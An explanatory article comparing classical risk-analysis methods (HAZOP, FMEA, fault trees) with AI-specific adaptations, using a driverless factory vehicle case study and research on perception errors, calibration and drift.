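# Risk analysis for AI functions with uncertain outputs: FMEA, fault trees and HAZOP compared with AI-specific methods

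## What a risk analysis does and why AI outputs are hard to analyse

Risk analysis is the part of safety engineering in which a team works out how a product or process could cause harm, how likely the harm is and how severe it would be. Three methods are especially common. In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), the team asks what would happen if there were more of each intended behaviour of a system, less of it, none at all or the reverse. In a failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), the team asks how each part could fail and traces the effects. In a fault tree analysis (FTA), the team starts from an unwanted event, such as a collision, and works back to the combinations of causes that could produce it.

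Engineers developed FMEA, fault trees and HAZOP for conventional equipment with a written specification of its intended behaviour. Manufacturers now use AI functions for some of the same work. An AI function is a task in a product or process, such as detecting people, whose output comes from a model trained on data. That output can be wrong even when every part works, and safety specialists disagree about what this means for the older methods.

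### The factory vehicle

Colin Chambers works in the science division of the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator. His paper *A Risk Assessment Approach for Artificial Intelligence (AI) based Systems* (Chambers, 2025) describes a small driverless flatbed vehicle that works inside a manufacturing cell. It picks up raw materials, delivers them to the processing machines, collects the finished parts and takes them to the next station. The shop floor layout keeps changing, and the vehicle has no guide wires or magnetic tracks to follow. It has cameras and LiDAR, a sensor that measures distance with laser light, and it must avoid people, pallets, moving equipment and other vehicles like it. An AI "black box" makes all the steering and speed decisions from the sensor data.

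Chambers labels the worksheets in this case study as conceptual and gives no field data to support their entries. The assessment covers only AI-related hazards, not hardware faults. HSE funded the work, but its contents do not necessarily reflect HSE policy.

### Hazards, faults and failures

The terms used in risk analysis are older than AI, and safety standards define them slightly differently. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) compares the definitions in three standards. ISO 26262, a road-vehicle standard, defines harm as physical injury to people. UL 4600, a standard for autonomous vehicles, uses a broader concept of loss that also covers animals, property and the environment. A hazard is a condition of a system that can lead to harm, such as the factory vehicle driving towards a person it has not detected. If the person steps aside, there was a hazard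 but no harm. A stationary vehicle can also be a hazard. The San Francisco fire department reported 74 incidents of robotaxis interfering with its work, including some where the robotaxi had stopped in the way.

Risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity. The European Union's AI Act uses this definition, but in *AI-Related Risk*, Zanotti, Chiffi and Schiaffonati (2024) consider it not detailed enough for deciding what to do about a risk. They borrow a more detailed approach from the study of natural disasters, where analysts look separately at the hazard, who is exposed to it and how vulnerable those people are. This is useful on a factory floor because it points to remedies that don't require changing the AI. A manager can fence off the work cell to reduce exposure, or issue steel-capped boots to reduce vulnerability.

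Four further terms describe how things go wrong. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) defines them following an international vocabulary for software engineering. An error is an incorrect state of the system or a human action that leads to an incorrect result, and a fault is an error as it appears in the software. A failure occurs when a system can no longer perform a required function, or cannot perform it within specified limits. The failure mode is the form that the failure takes. For example, if a programmer confuses feet with metres when writing a vehicle's braking software, the confusion is the error and the wrong line of code is the fault. The failure occurs when the vehicle does not stop within its specified distance, and an analyst would record the failure mode as "brakes too late".

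Failures also differ in their causes. A brake pad wearing out is a random failure. Nobody can say when a particular pad will go, but a manufacturer can test a thousand of them and measure the rate. Software does not wear out, but it can have systematic failures, which have a fixed cause and recur whenever the triggering conditions do. In Khlaaf's example, two processes wrongly access the same variable at the same moment, and the result will be wrong whenever the timing is wrong until someone changes the design. Because nothing is wearing out, there is no wear rate to look up for this kind of failure.

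### What makes an AI output uncertain

AI outputs are hard to analyse partly because of how AI functions are developed. In ordinary software development, an engineer writes down what the program should do, and a tester can check the program against that description. In machine learning, representative data sets replace the detailed specification (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025, *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*). The developers collect inputs and pair each with the right answer. A training procedure then adjusts the model until its answers come close to those in the collection, and the developers hope it will also do well on other inputs. Nobody writes down what a person looks like from the height of a flatbed trolley. Nobody can test every case either, since a single high-definition video frame consists of more than six million numbers. Paterson and colleagues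 use a road-sign detector as a worked example. It might miss a stop sign, put a sign in the wrong place, or confuse a 30 mph limit with a 60.

How often such mistakes happen depends heavily on the input. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (Taylor, Picón and Dhakal, 2026) tested an unmodified standard object detector. Such a detector gives each finding a confidence score, and the system ignores findings that score below a threshold chosen by the user. With the threshold set to give a 20% miss rate on clear days, the detector missed between 28% and 36% of objects at night. Lowering the threshold brought the night-time miss rate back to 20%, but the detector then raised between 43 and 117 false alarms per image. A factory vehicle that braked for all of them would hardly move. The paper also points out that a miss leaves no trace while the system is running, because the log shows no object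 on the road.

Confidence scores can help with this, for example by letting a vehicle slow down when the score is low, but only if they are calibrated, meaning that about nine in ten findings with a score of 0.9 are right. Burton and Herd (2023), in *Addressing Uncertainty in the Safety Assurance of Machine-Learning*, warn that a model's scores need not match its actual chance of being correct, because the mathematical conditions for reliable learning often do not hold in practice. According to *Rethinking Post-Hoc Calibration in Semantic Segmentation* (2026), modern models that label an image pixel by pixel often remain miscalibrated. Developers can correct the scores after training using further labelled data, but the correction may stop working when conditions change. In tests of three-dimensional object detectors, *Query2Uncertainty* (2026) found that the usual corrections left scores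 on corrupted inputs about as poorly calibrated as no correction. Corrections that accounted for how closely an input resembled familiar data worked better.

Inputs unlike the training data also reduce accuracy. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (Deshmukh, Hambarde and Proença, 2026) surveys how object detectors perform in new surroundings and separates several kinds of change. On the factory floor, new lamps would change the appearance of everything, a new make of pallet truck would add a kind of object that was not in the training data, and a rearranged hall would put familiar objects against new backgrounds. Later stages of a detector cannot correct some of the resulting errors. Many detectors first propose regions of the image that may contain something and then classify what is in them. If no proposed region covers a person, the detector will miss that person even with a better classifier.

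Such changes can also happen gradually, in a system that worked well at first. Drift is a change over time in the inputs, or in their relation to the right output, that makes a trained model less accurate. For example, the factory floor may darken with oil and tyre marks, which changes the images. Or the factory may repaint its lanes so that yellow lines, which used to mark storage, now mark a walkway. The images then look much the same, but the right response to them is different. The model itself doesn't change in either case. Burton and Herd make a similar point about safety arguments, whose assumptions about the surroundings can stop being true. An analysis done before the launch can therefore go out of date even if nobody changes the vehicle.

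Engineers mostly cannot look inside an AI model to see why it gives the answers it does. Nolte, Salem and colleagues (2025), in *What's Really Different with AI?*, describe AI models as highly nonlinear estimators with up to trillions of interacting parameters, too complex for a person to follow. The nonlinearity makes the models powerful, but it also means that a slight variation in the input can change the output a great deal, so a test on one image is weak evidence about an image that looks almost the same.

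### Chance, missing knowledge and unpredictability

An AI output can be uncertain for two reasons. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance, such as noise in a camera image, and more training data would not reduce it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge that someone could in principle acquire. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali, 2026) gives a standard way of adding the two. Across all the models that are plausible given the training data, the total variance of a prediction is the average of the variances within each model (chance) plus the variance between the models' average predictions (missing knowledge).

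Suppose, for example, that a camera image may show a person behind a pallet, and that two models are equally plausible. If both models assign a probability of 0.5 to a person being there, the formula gives a total variance of 0.25, all of it from chance. If one assigns a probability of 1 and the other 0, the combined prediction is still 0.5 and the total variance is still 0.25, but all of it comes from missing knowledge. More training images would settle the matter only in the second case, and only if they were relevant. If the vehicle has moved to a new factory hall, more images of the old one would help little.

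The boundary between the two kinds of uncertainty is less firm than the formula suggests. Haußmann and colleagues note that the roll of a die is deterministic given enough information about the throw, and random only in a description that omits it. Similarly, a figure that is blurred in one camera's image may be clear in a better camera's. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, go further and argue that the field's definitions contradict each other. They consider a learner that has narrowed the possibilities to two models which disagree completely. Some researchers would call its epistemic uncertainty maximal because the models disagree, and others would call it close to nil because only two candidates are left. They also cite experiments in which estimates of the two kinds of uncertainty rose and fell almost together, with rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999. For a risk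 analyst, the distinction is still a fair guide to what kind of remedy to try, but separate figures for each kind in a worksheet would look more exact than they are.

A model's outputs can be uncertain even if the model itself doesn't behave randomly. Khlaaf calls the behaviour of machine-learning models non-deterministic, and some models do choose their outputs partly at random. But a detector whose parameters are fixed after training will be either right every time or wrong every time it receives the same image on the same hardware and software. Its behaviour is hard to predict because nobody knows which images it will receive or can work out beforehand what it will do with each one.

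The wrong outputs of a fixed network resemble systematic failures in that they recur whenever the same conditions do, so an error rate depends on the conditions in the test. The figure of 28% to 36% from Taylor and colleagues applies to the detector on the night-time roads in the test images, and would be different on other roads. Burton and Herd conclude more generally that any measured failure rate only approximates the rate in use, because nobody can fully describe how often each kind of input will occur.

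### A hazard with nothing broken

ISO 26262 treats hazards as the result of malfunctioning behaviour. Koopman and Widen observe that this approach implicitly assumes a system will be safe if it perfectly carries out its design intent. ISO 21448 covers cases where that assumption fails. Its central term is functional insufficiency, a limitation of a function that causes a hazard even though nothing has broken.

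In one row of Chambers's HAZOP worksheet, the vehicle misinterprets a reflective floor as open space. This could happen if light from a window fell on a polished floor and the glare washed out the lower half of a steel cabinet. The camera would record the glare accurately, and the model would compute exactly the function it acquired in training, but the result for this image would be "free floor", so the vehicle would not brake. *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023) describes more generally how a triggering condition (here the glare) activates an insufficiency in one element, whose erroneous output then contributes to hazardous behaviour of the whole vehicle, such as a lack of braking. Chambers lists drift in a sensor's calibration as a second possible cause. That would be an ordinary equipment fault, which replacing or readjusting the sensor would fix, whereas glare involves no faulty part to replace.

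Shiny surfaces mislead real systems, though not always in this direction. Xue, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Indoor Obstacle Discovery on Reflective Ground via Monocular Camera*, collected more than 3,400 images from 15 scenes with reflective floors. In one example they show, existing models mistook the reflections of a plant and a gate for obstacles and missed the real ones. Laser sensors can also fail. *GlassGuard* (2026) explains that laser light may pass through glass, so a solid barrier never appears on the robot's map.

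Whether the reflective floor case is also a systematic failure depends on the specification. If the specification required the vehicle to cope with polished floors, the vehicle failed to perform within its specified limits, but if it never mentioned floors, the vehicle violated nothing, even though the damage to the cabinet is the same. ISO 21448 covers both situations, as a limit in technical performance or as a gap in the specification. The manufacturer could also exclude polished floors from the operational design domain (ODD), the stated conditions in which the system is designed to work. But Koopman and Widen point out that keeping within such limits has usually depended on a human operator. With no driver on board, the vehicle itself has to stay out of excluded areas, or respond safely if it ends up in one.

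Specialists disagree about what this means for the established methods. Khlaaf regards FMEA and FTA as unsuitable for AI-based systems, because engineers designed both methods around random failures. Chambers thinks engineers can adapt HAZOP, FMEA and FTA to such systems. Nolte and colleagues would first analyse how the whole vehicle should behave in its surroundings, and carry out the AI-specific analyses as part of that work.

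## HAZOP: searching for deviations when the intended behaviour is not fully specified

Engineers at the British chemical company ICI developed HAZOP in the 1960s to find weaknesses in the designs of new plants. In 1963, three people met three days a week for four months to work through the design of one phenol plant. The method is still slow because the team has to ask how each part of a design could depart from what its designers intended.

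### The procedure

The team first divides the system into nodes, which are sections small enough that someone can state what each one should do. In a chemical plant, a node might be a length of pipe with its pump. In the factory vehicle, it might be the speed command that the AI function sends to the motor. The team writes down the node's design intent and picks a parameter, such as flow or speed. A University of Idaho textbook describes the remaining steps as a loop. The team combines the parameter with a guide word to form a possible deviation, identifies its causes and consequences, judges whether the existing safeguards are adequate, and suggests an action if they are not. It repeats this for each guide word, then moves to the next parameter and then the next node, while a recorder enters the results in a worksheet.

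There are seven basic guide words:

| Guide word | Meaning | Example in a pipe |
|---|---|---|
| No | None of the intent happens | No flow |
| More | Too much of something | Flow too high |
| Less | Too little of something | Flow too low |
| As well as | Something extra happens | A contaminant flows with the liquid |
| Part of | Only some of the intent happens | One ingredient of a mixture is missing |
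| Reverse | The opposite happens | Liquid flows backwards |
| Other than | Something else happens instead | The wrong liquid flows |

Teams that study software often add *early*, *late*, *before* and *after*. Some combinations make no sense, and the team skips them.

Suppose the design intent for the vehicle's speed command is that it never exceeds 0.5 metres per second while a person is within three metres. Applying the guide word *more* gives the deviation that the vehicle does 1 metre per second beside a person. The cause could be a wheel sensor that reads low, or a model that outputs too high a value. If the vehicle brakes at 1 metre per second squared, it needs 50 centimetres to stop instead of 12.5, because braking distance grows with the square of the speed. There is an emergency stop button, but somebody has to see the danger and reach it in time. The team might therefore recommend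 a simple limiter in the motor controller that caps the speed in areas where people work, regardless of what the AI function commands.

With the guide word *late*, the command to slow down is correct but arrives half a second after it should. At 1.5 metres per second, the vehicle travels another 75 centimetres in that time. A processor that takes longer to process crowded scenes could cause this delay, and the log might look normal because every command in it is correct. The team might ask for a timer that stops the vehicle if no new command arrives within a tenth of a second.

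The team could fill in both rows without knowing how the model works. The speed command has a limit and a deadline, so the team can recognise a deviation whatever its cause.

### When nobody can write down the intent

*Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021), which applied HAZOP to an underwater vehicle, explains that the method assumes harmful events come from deviations from the intended design or operation. A team therefore needs a stated intention to identify deviations. For the part of the factory vehicle that detects people, the obvious intention is "detect every person near the vehicle". This doesn't specify whether to count a driver inside a forklift cab, a forearm sticking out from behind a pallet, or a worker's reflection in a steel door. A team could settle these three cases but would soon meet others. It would also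 have to specify which of the possible camera images contain a forearm.

*Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a report by the British safety consultancy Adelard for the UK's nuclear regulator, discusses this problem in detail. Engineers often cannot specify the right behaviour of an AI component for every input, so they also cannot identify every way it could fail. If they had a definite rule for the right output in all cases, they could probably program it and would not need AI. The training data that stand in for a specification may not match what the designers meant. For example, if the people who labelled the images left out drivers in forklift cabs, the model learns a definition of "person" that excludes those drivers, even if the requirements document includes them.

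The guide words still produce deviations for such a node. *No* means that the vehicle fails to detect a person, and *other than* means that it mistakes a person for a pallet, but the team already knew about both. The worksheet's causes column is harder to fill in. An experienced engineer can list the causes of no flow in a pipe, such as closed valves, blockages and failed pumps. The causes of a missed person are combinations of lighting, posture, clothing, background and whatever the model learned in training, and nobody can list them all.

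Adelard advises analysing the whole system before the AI component, and applying guide words to the components and the data that flow between them. This preserves much of HAZOP's value. The rows for the speed command are just as useful without a definition of a person, and the speed limiter would reduce the harm from a missed detection. But neither helps the team work out when the vehicle will miss someone.

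For some robots, even listing the nodes is difficult. *ARGOS* (2026) criticises hazard analyses that start from a fixed list of functions, such as "navigate" and "lift", because a robot that takes open-ended instructions has no such list. The factory vehicle fetches and delivers, so its tasks can be listed in advance. But if a user tells a household robot to "put this somewhere the children can't reach", that instruction creates a new task with new hazards.

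HAZOP's other weakness predates AI. *Hazard analysis of human–robot interactions with HAZOP–UML* (2016) points out that there is no systematic way to adapt the guide words to a new field, so the outcome depends greatly on the analysts and how well they work together. AI makes this worse because even a plant engineer with thirty years' experience of problems like blocked pipes may never have seen a miscalibrated confidence score.

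### CV-HAZOP: a checklist for camera images

In *CV-HAZOP*, Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues (2015) used HAZOP to decide which situations a set of test images for computer vision should contain. They chose it over FMEA and fault trees because it works for systems about which little is known at the start. They partly got around the missing specification by treating vision as a flow of information from the scene to the output, and counting anything that causes some of that information to be lost as a hazard, without defining the right output for each image.

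Their model has seven locations where this can happen: the light sources, the medium the light crosses, single objects, groups of objects, the camera's optics, its electronics and the algorithm. The team described these locations with 52 parameters and applied 17 guide words to each, which made 884 combinations. Seven of the guide words were the basic ones, and the other ten concerned space and time, such as *close* and *spatial periodic*. Some combinations had no sensible meaning and others had several, and the final checklist had 947 entries. According to Zendel, Murschitz and Humenberger, the work took nine computer vision experts a year.

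For example, *as well as*, applied to an object's reflectance, gives an object with both shiny and dull surfaces, whose glare can distort recognition. *Close*, applied to reflectance in a group of objects, gives a reflecting object nearer to the camera than expected, so the algorithm may mistake the mirrored scene for a real one. A team studying the factory vehicle's polished floor could have started from either entry.

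Zendel and colleagues then used the checklist to judge existing test data for stereo vision, in which an algorithm estimates distance from two cameras side by side. Six experts went through the 947 entries, discarded 552 as irrelevant to the task and set aside 106 that nobody could check from the images alone. They looked for the remaining 289 hazards in three widely used datasets. KITTI, a collection of street scenes, covered the most, with 76, or about a quarter. Two indoor collections contained 57 and 34. All three datasets lacked many effects of multiple light sources, the medium and the sensor. For each gap, the checklist entry roughly describes the test image to add.

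The researchers also tested whether the hazards affected the error rates of six stereo algorithms. Experts outlined the parts of the images where they saw a hazard. For every algorithm and dataset, the error rate inside the outlines was 1.05 to 2.23 times the rate for whole images. Boxes of the same size in random positions had about the same error rates as whole images, so the size of the outlined areas does not explain the difference. This is good evidence that the checklist describes difficult situations. It is weaker evidence about today's AI functions, because none of the six algorithms was a trained neural network.

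Later work extended the approach to trained models. *Analyzing Computer Vision Data* (2017) applied a tailored checklist to five stereo datasets and listed test cases that were still missing. *WildDash* (Zendel, Honauer and colleagues, 2018) used a risk analysis to design a new dataset of driving scenes and recorded which visual hazards each test case contained. *Unifying Panoptic Segmentation for Autonomous Driving* (2022) presented the dataset's successor, which added test images outside the range that the models were trained for.

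The results page of WildDash gives the loss from each hazard as a number. It divides the test images into those with none of the hazard, a little of it and a lot of it, and compares a model's scores on the three groups:

impact = min(score with a little, score with a lot) / max(score with none, score with a little) − 1

A model that scored 40 with no underexposure, 38 with a little and 30 with a lot would have an impact of 30/40 − 1, or −25%. Underexposure lowered the scores of three models on the page by 20% to 28%, and overexposure lowered them by 7% to 15%. For a factory with dark corners, figures like these are more useful than a worksheet row that reads "person not detected", but they would have to come from images of that factory.

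### HILLS: three levels of analysis

The CV-HAZOP checklist covers what reaches the camera and what happens to it there, but little of how developers build a model. Qi, Ryan Conmy and colleagues addressed model development in *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2022). Their method, HILLS, splits the analysis into three levels. They tried it on an underwater vehicle that finds a dock by camera and steers itself in.

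The system level is close to ordinary HAZOP, with the user, the hardware and data transmission as its nodes. One row applies the guide word *no* to the data flow from the camera to the classifier. Without this data, the vehicle takes no action, so the current pushes it about and its path becomes erratic. The recommended safeguards include a second guidance system that uses sound.

The second level covers the steps of development, with nodes such as data collection, labelling and the choice of training settings. Qi and colleagues gave some existing guide words new meanings for this level, so that *less* means too little data and *part of* means an incomplete definition or setting. They also added *wrong*, *invalid*, *incomplete*, *incapable* (for data that nobody can label) and *perturbed* (for data that an attacker has altered). A wrong label, for example, leads to low prediction accuracy.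 They call this a latent hazard because it causes harm only when a vehicle acts on what the model learned from the label.

The third level covers the steps inside the model. Its two nodes are feature extraction, where the model picks out patterns in the image, and object detection. In a typical row, the deviation is *wrong* extraction, the latent hazard is loss of information from the image, and the cause is an unsuitable setting in one of the network's layers.

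The second of the two new levels is more convincing because it again has a design intent. A developer can write labelling instructions, and a team can ask what would happen if the labellers followed only part of them. For the factory vehicle, labellers might draw boxes around fully visible workers but skip those half hidden by pallets. Inside the model, nobody specified which features a given layer should extract, so a team can tell that it extracted the wrong ones only by noticing that the final output was wrong. Some of the remedies at this level, such as "using deeper layers", are general advice on building models.

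Connecting the levels also proved hard. Qi and colleagues suggest looking for the same guide word at two levels, so that "no localisation" during development might be linked with "no action" in the water. They concede that choosing guide words is quite subjective, and that the linking works only in the ideal case where experts use identical words. They also sketch a network of probabilities between causes and safeguards, using made-up figures for illustration. One of Qi's HILLS co-authors worked at Adelard, whose 2026 report still lists a broad base of AI failure patterns and related guide words as future research.

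### The HSE case study's guide words

Chambers took a more direct route in the case study of the factory vehicle and made common AI problems into guide words. The published excerpt of the worksheet has five rows, shortened here:

| Guide word | Parameter | Deviation | A possible cause | A recommended action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misinterpretation | Sensor input | Vehicle takes a reflective floor for open space | Glare | Validate sensor data in real time |
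| Bias amplification | Training data quality | Detection is biased for certain objects, such as dark ones | Too little diversity in the training data | Add unusual cases to the training data |
| Overconfidence | Model confidence | Vehicle is too sure of its clearance and attempts risky manoeuvres | Inadequate validation of confidence scores | Include uncertainty estimates in path planning |
| Drift | Algorithm state | Performance degrades over time and movements become erratic | Changes in the surroundings | Develop real-time drift detection |
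| Generalisation failure | Feature importance | Vehicle responds wrongly to an unfamiliar arrangement of obstacles | Too few novel situations in training | Build robust simulation environments |

The full worksheet also lists existing safeguards, which may be the most useful column for an ordinary safety engineer. For the biased detector, the safeguards are visual alarms and reduced speed zones. If the alarm light comes on only when the vehicle detects someone, it will stay off for the worker in dark overalls whom the detector misses. A zone-wide speed limit will still protect that worker.

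A classical guide word such as *more* describes a deviation only when combined with a parameter such as speed, pressure or temperature, and each combination raises a new question. The new word *overconfidence* already describes a complete deviation, so applying it to "model confidence" adds almost nothing. Three of the five rows would also follow from the classical words: *more* model confidence than is justified is overconfidence, *less* variety in the training data leads to bias, and a floor that the vehicle reads as something *other than* a floor is a misinterpretation. Chambers' main addition to HAZOP was the parameters, such as training data quality and model confidence.

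*Drift* is more plausibly a new guide word. The classical words for time concern events that come too early, too late or in the wrong order, and a team could easily work through all of them without thinking about a slow decline over months. The new words would also be more productive if a team applied each one to every node. *Drift* applied to the sensor input might suggest a lens that slowly gathers oil. *Overconfidence* applied to object detection might suggest the vehicle labelling a crouching worker as a pallet with a score of 0.95.

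### Finding hazards or naming them

A sceptic could say that such words add little, because an engineer who knows what drift is will raise it anyway and one who has never heard of it will not get far with the word alone. Neither Chambers nor Qi and colleagues compared a team that used the new words with one that used the old words or none, so their worksheets don't show whether the new words help. Zendel and colleagues report that the combinations led their analysts to interpretations that would otherwise have been hard to find, but this is the analysts' own impression. The study's measurements show that the hazards were difficult for the algorithms, but not whether anyone had thought of them before.

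The most direct evidence comes from a small workshop on ethical hazards. Menon and Rainer (2025), in *Identifying Ethical Hazards in Safety-Critical Systems*, asked five people to analyse an assistive robot with general guide words such as *more*, *less* and *opposite*. The participants ran out of time before trying every combination, but these words were enough for them to name hazards missing from the usual lists, including erosion of the user's confidence. They thought they would not have found a number of their hazards without the method. There was no comparison group, and new ethical hazards may be easier to find than new physical ones because the existing lists are shorter. All the participants said the discussion after the guide word was the most useful part.

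This fits what the method's users have long said about it. The 2016 paper on human–robot interactions describes guide words as a way to stimulate imaginative ideas and start discussions. An incomplete list of prompts can therefore still be useful, because its purpose is to widen the search. A finished worksheet is evidence that people looked in many places, but it does not show that a detector has no other dangerous failures. Adelard doubts that any failure analysis of an AI component can give much confidence of that kind.

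It also suggests that a fairer test would count only what the prompts add. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) proposes a similar exercise for people who decide whether an AI system is safe enough. They have 90 minutes, six guide words (including *partial*, *deferred* and *assumed*) and no automated help to produce objections to the safety case that nobody has already recorded. A manufacturer could do the same with the factory vehicle by asking the team to list every hazard it can think of before giving it the guide words.

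## FMEA: scoring failure modes when their frequency is unknown

A HAZOP team can finish with dozens of possible deviations and no way to decide which to deal with first. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), the team also scores and ranks the failures it lists. The US armed forces described the procedure in 1949, NASA's contractors used versions of it in the 1960s, and car makers took it up in the 1970s. When the analysis includes a ranking by criticality, as in Chambers's case study of the factory vehicle, engineers often call it FMECA.

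### The worksheet and its formula

An FMEA worksheet has a row for each way a part can fail. The brake pads of the factory vehicle, for example, have the function of stopping it within a set distance. One failure mode is that they grip too weakly. The cause is wear, and the effect is that the vehicle overshoots and may hit someone. The team writes down the existing controls, such as a monthly inspection, and then gives three scores from 1 to 10. Severity (S) is how bad the effect would be. Occurrence (O) is how often the failure happens. Detection (D) is how likely the failure is to escape notice before it does harm, so a high score is bad. The product of the three is the risk priority number (RPN):

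RPN = S × O × D

If the team scores the worn pads at 8, 3 and 4, the RPN is 96. The team might then recommend a sensor that warns of a thin pad between inspections. If the sensor lowers the detection score to 2, the RPN falls to 48.

Reference tables tie the scores to frequencies. *Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications* (Mercolli, Rominger and Shi, 2022) uses tables from radiation therapy, in which an occurrence score of 1 means that the failure happens less than 0.01% of the time and a 10 means more than 5%. The lowest detection score means that a failure has less than a one in 10,000 chance of going unnoticed, and the highest means more than a one in five chance. A guide for manufacturers, *PFMEA Severity Occurence Detection Criteria*, uses defects per million opportunities. Such tables suit products like brake pads, for which there are many recorded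 failures.

A typical FMEA also assumes that only one thing fails at a time and that every input to the part under study is normal. The assumption about inputs suits AI functions poorly, because many of their errors come from unusual but genuine inputs, such as glare from a polished floor.

The RPN has weaknesses even for brake pads. The scores only rank failures, so a severity of 8 is worse than a 4 but not necessarily twice as bad, yet it counts twice as much in the formula. On the radiation therapy scale, going from the lowest occurrence score to the highest multiplies the RPN by ten, although the frequency rises by a factor of at least 500. Mercolli and colleagues themselves ask whether multiplying the three scores is meaningful. A handbook that the US and German car industries published jointly in 2019 replaced the RPN with a lookup table that gives severity the most weight, but a team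 still needs an occurrence score to use it. The RPN is still common, and FRIES, a trust score for AI systems, derives from FMEA.

### Four scores for the factory vehicle

Chambers's worksheet has four rows, shortened here and put in order of RPN:

| Failure mode | A possible cause | Effect | S | O | D | RPN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision system misinterprets its surroundings | Unfamiliar lighting | Vehicle fails to detect a person in its path | 9 | 5 | 7 | 315 |
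| Contamination of the training data | Corrupted data sources | Poor performance in particular situations | 8 | 3 | 9 | 216 |
| Path planner does not settle on a route | Too little exploration in training | Erratic movements, longer journeys | 7 | 4 | 6 | 168 |
| Adversarial attack on the sensor input | Someone feeds in malicious data | Vehicle fails to detect a real obstacle | 10 | 2 | 8 | 160 |

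Chambers does not test how the ranking responds to changes in the scores, but this can be calculated. An adversarial attack, in which someone alters an input to make the model err, has the highest severity of the four and the lowest RPN. A team following the ranking would deal with it last, after a planning fault that mostly wastes time. If its occurrence score were 3 instead of 2, its RPN would be 240 and it would move up to second place. Neither occurrence score is based on a measurement. Attacks don't have a natural rate as worn pads do, because somebody decides to carry them out, and a score of 2 could be out of date the day after someone publishes instructions. A common remedy is to review every failure mode with a severity of 9 or 10, whatever its RPN.

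The misinterpretation row is just as sensitive. If the team knows only that its occurrence score is between 2 and 8, the RPN could be anything from 9 × 2 × 7 = 126 to 9 × 8 × 7 = 504. Misinterpretation stays first in the ranking if the score is 4 or more, but drops to second at 3 and to last at 2. So the order of work depends on one or two points in a score that nobody has measured.

Averaging the team's opinions would hide this. The guide for manufacturers allows averaging for neighbouring categories, so if one member says 2 and another says 6, the team records a 4. For wider disagreements, the team must agree on a number everyone can accept. An average of 4 would put misinterpretation first with an RPN of 252, and the worksheet would no longer show that one member had ranked it last.

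Quality Digest, a trade magazine, suggests taking the occurrence score from test results, so that a model with 94% accuracy has a failure rate of about 6%. That rate would score 10, the maximum, on the radiation therapy scale. But an error in one image rarely causes the vehicle to fail. At ten images a second, a 6% error rate means 2,160 misread images an hour, and most would do no harm, because the model reads the next image correctly or nobody is nearby. Ten misread images in a row beside a worker could be fatal, and the accuracy figure doesn't measure how often such runs happen.

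The rows also overlap. Contaminated training data could cause the vehicle to misinterpret a scene in unfamiliar lighting, so the same accident would appear twice in the worksheet. And the detection scores seem to measure different things. For the training data, detection presumably means noticing bad data before the model learns from them, while for a missed person it means noticing the mistake before the vehicle arrives.

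### Measured rates and design flaws

Khlaaf would not use FMEA to rank these failures. Her paper was posted to the preprint server arXiv only in June 2026 but dates from March 2023, so it predates some attempts to adapt FMEA to machine learning.

She argues that FMEA works for hardware because engineers know what each part should do and have measured how long it lasts, for example as a mean time between failures. Software failures are systematic, so there is no such figure to measure, and trying to produce one would distract from the design flaw that causes the failure. Machine learning makes this harder because a model's design determines how it learns but not what it learns, so a team could review the design thoroughly and still not know how the model will behave.

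Khlaaf also objects that FMEA examines individual components, so it can miss failures that no single component causes. For example, two factory vehicles might meet in a narrow aisle and each stop to let the other pass. If the aisle leads to a fire exit, the blockage is a hazard, even though both detectors worked and both planners followed their rule. She would keep FMEA for component defects, within a wider assessment that includes methods such as STPA, which is used to find hazards in control and feedback.

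The objection about parts applies to any worksheet that treats components one by one, while the objection about random failures mainly affects the occurrence score and therefore the RPN. A team can list failure modes, effects and controls without knowing any rates, and Chambers's recommended actions, such as automatically checking the integrity of training data, would make sense without the numbers.

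Khlaaf's alternative also leaves the failure frequency unknown. She rates each hazard by its probability and severity under defined operating conditions, but says that determining the probability of failure in AI systems is an open problem. In one illustration, she rates the likelihood of a language model producing biased text as "occasional", a category that covers probabilities from one in 1,000 to one in 10.

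Software engineers have an older method for dealing with missing failure rates, which is to apply stricter development procedures to more dangerous functions. Khlaaf thinks that for machine learning, these procedures would also have to cover where the data comes from and how it is handled. She adds that such procedures reduce risks but do not identify them. An FMEA of the development process is meant to help with both.

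### ML FMEA: analysing how developers build the model

Schmitt, Seifert and colleagues (2025), in *Introducing The ML FMEA*, treat a model as a factory treats a finished part. Most of them work for Torc, which develops self-driving trucks, and Seifert works for the testing company TÜV Rheinland. Manufacturers have long used a variant called process FMEA, in which each row concerns a step of production, such as tightening a bolt, and the ways it could go wrong. Schmitt and colleagues apply it to eleven steps in the development and use of a model. For each step, they list failures together with practices that machine-learning engineers already use against them:

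| Step | One of the listed failures |
|---|---|
| 1. Collect data requests | The team asks for too little data, or the wrong kind |
| 2. Collect data | The data do not match the request |
| 3. Ingest data | Delays leave the model training on outdated information |
| 4. Validate data | Corrupt data slip through |
| 5. Preprocess data | Poor handling of missing values introduces a bias |
| 6. Train model | The model fits its training data too closely |
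| 7. Tune model | Unsuitable settings make it less accurate |
| 8. Analyse model | The team relies on a single measure of performance |
| 9. Deploy model | Poor monitoring lets a decline go unnoticed |
| 10. Validate model | The test data are not representative |
| 11. Analyse model feedback | Nobody notices drift |

In step 3, for example, the camera and the LiDAR may not record at the same moment. If the factory vehicle's camera lags by a fifth of a second, it will show a person walking at 1.5 metres per second 30 centimetres from where the LiDAR places them, and the model will learn from mismatched pairs of measurements. Schmitt and colleagues recommend time stamps, synchronisation and cross-checks between the sensors.

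In step 10, the test data may depend on the training data. If a developer films the factory for an hour and splits the frames at random into training and test sets, nearly every test image will have a training image taken a fraction of a second earlier. The model will score well, but the score won't show that it can handle anything new. Collecting a separate test set, perhaps on a different shift or in another hall, avoids this problem.

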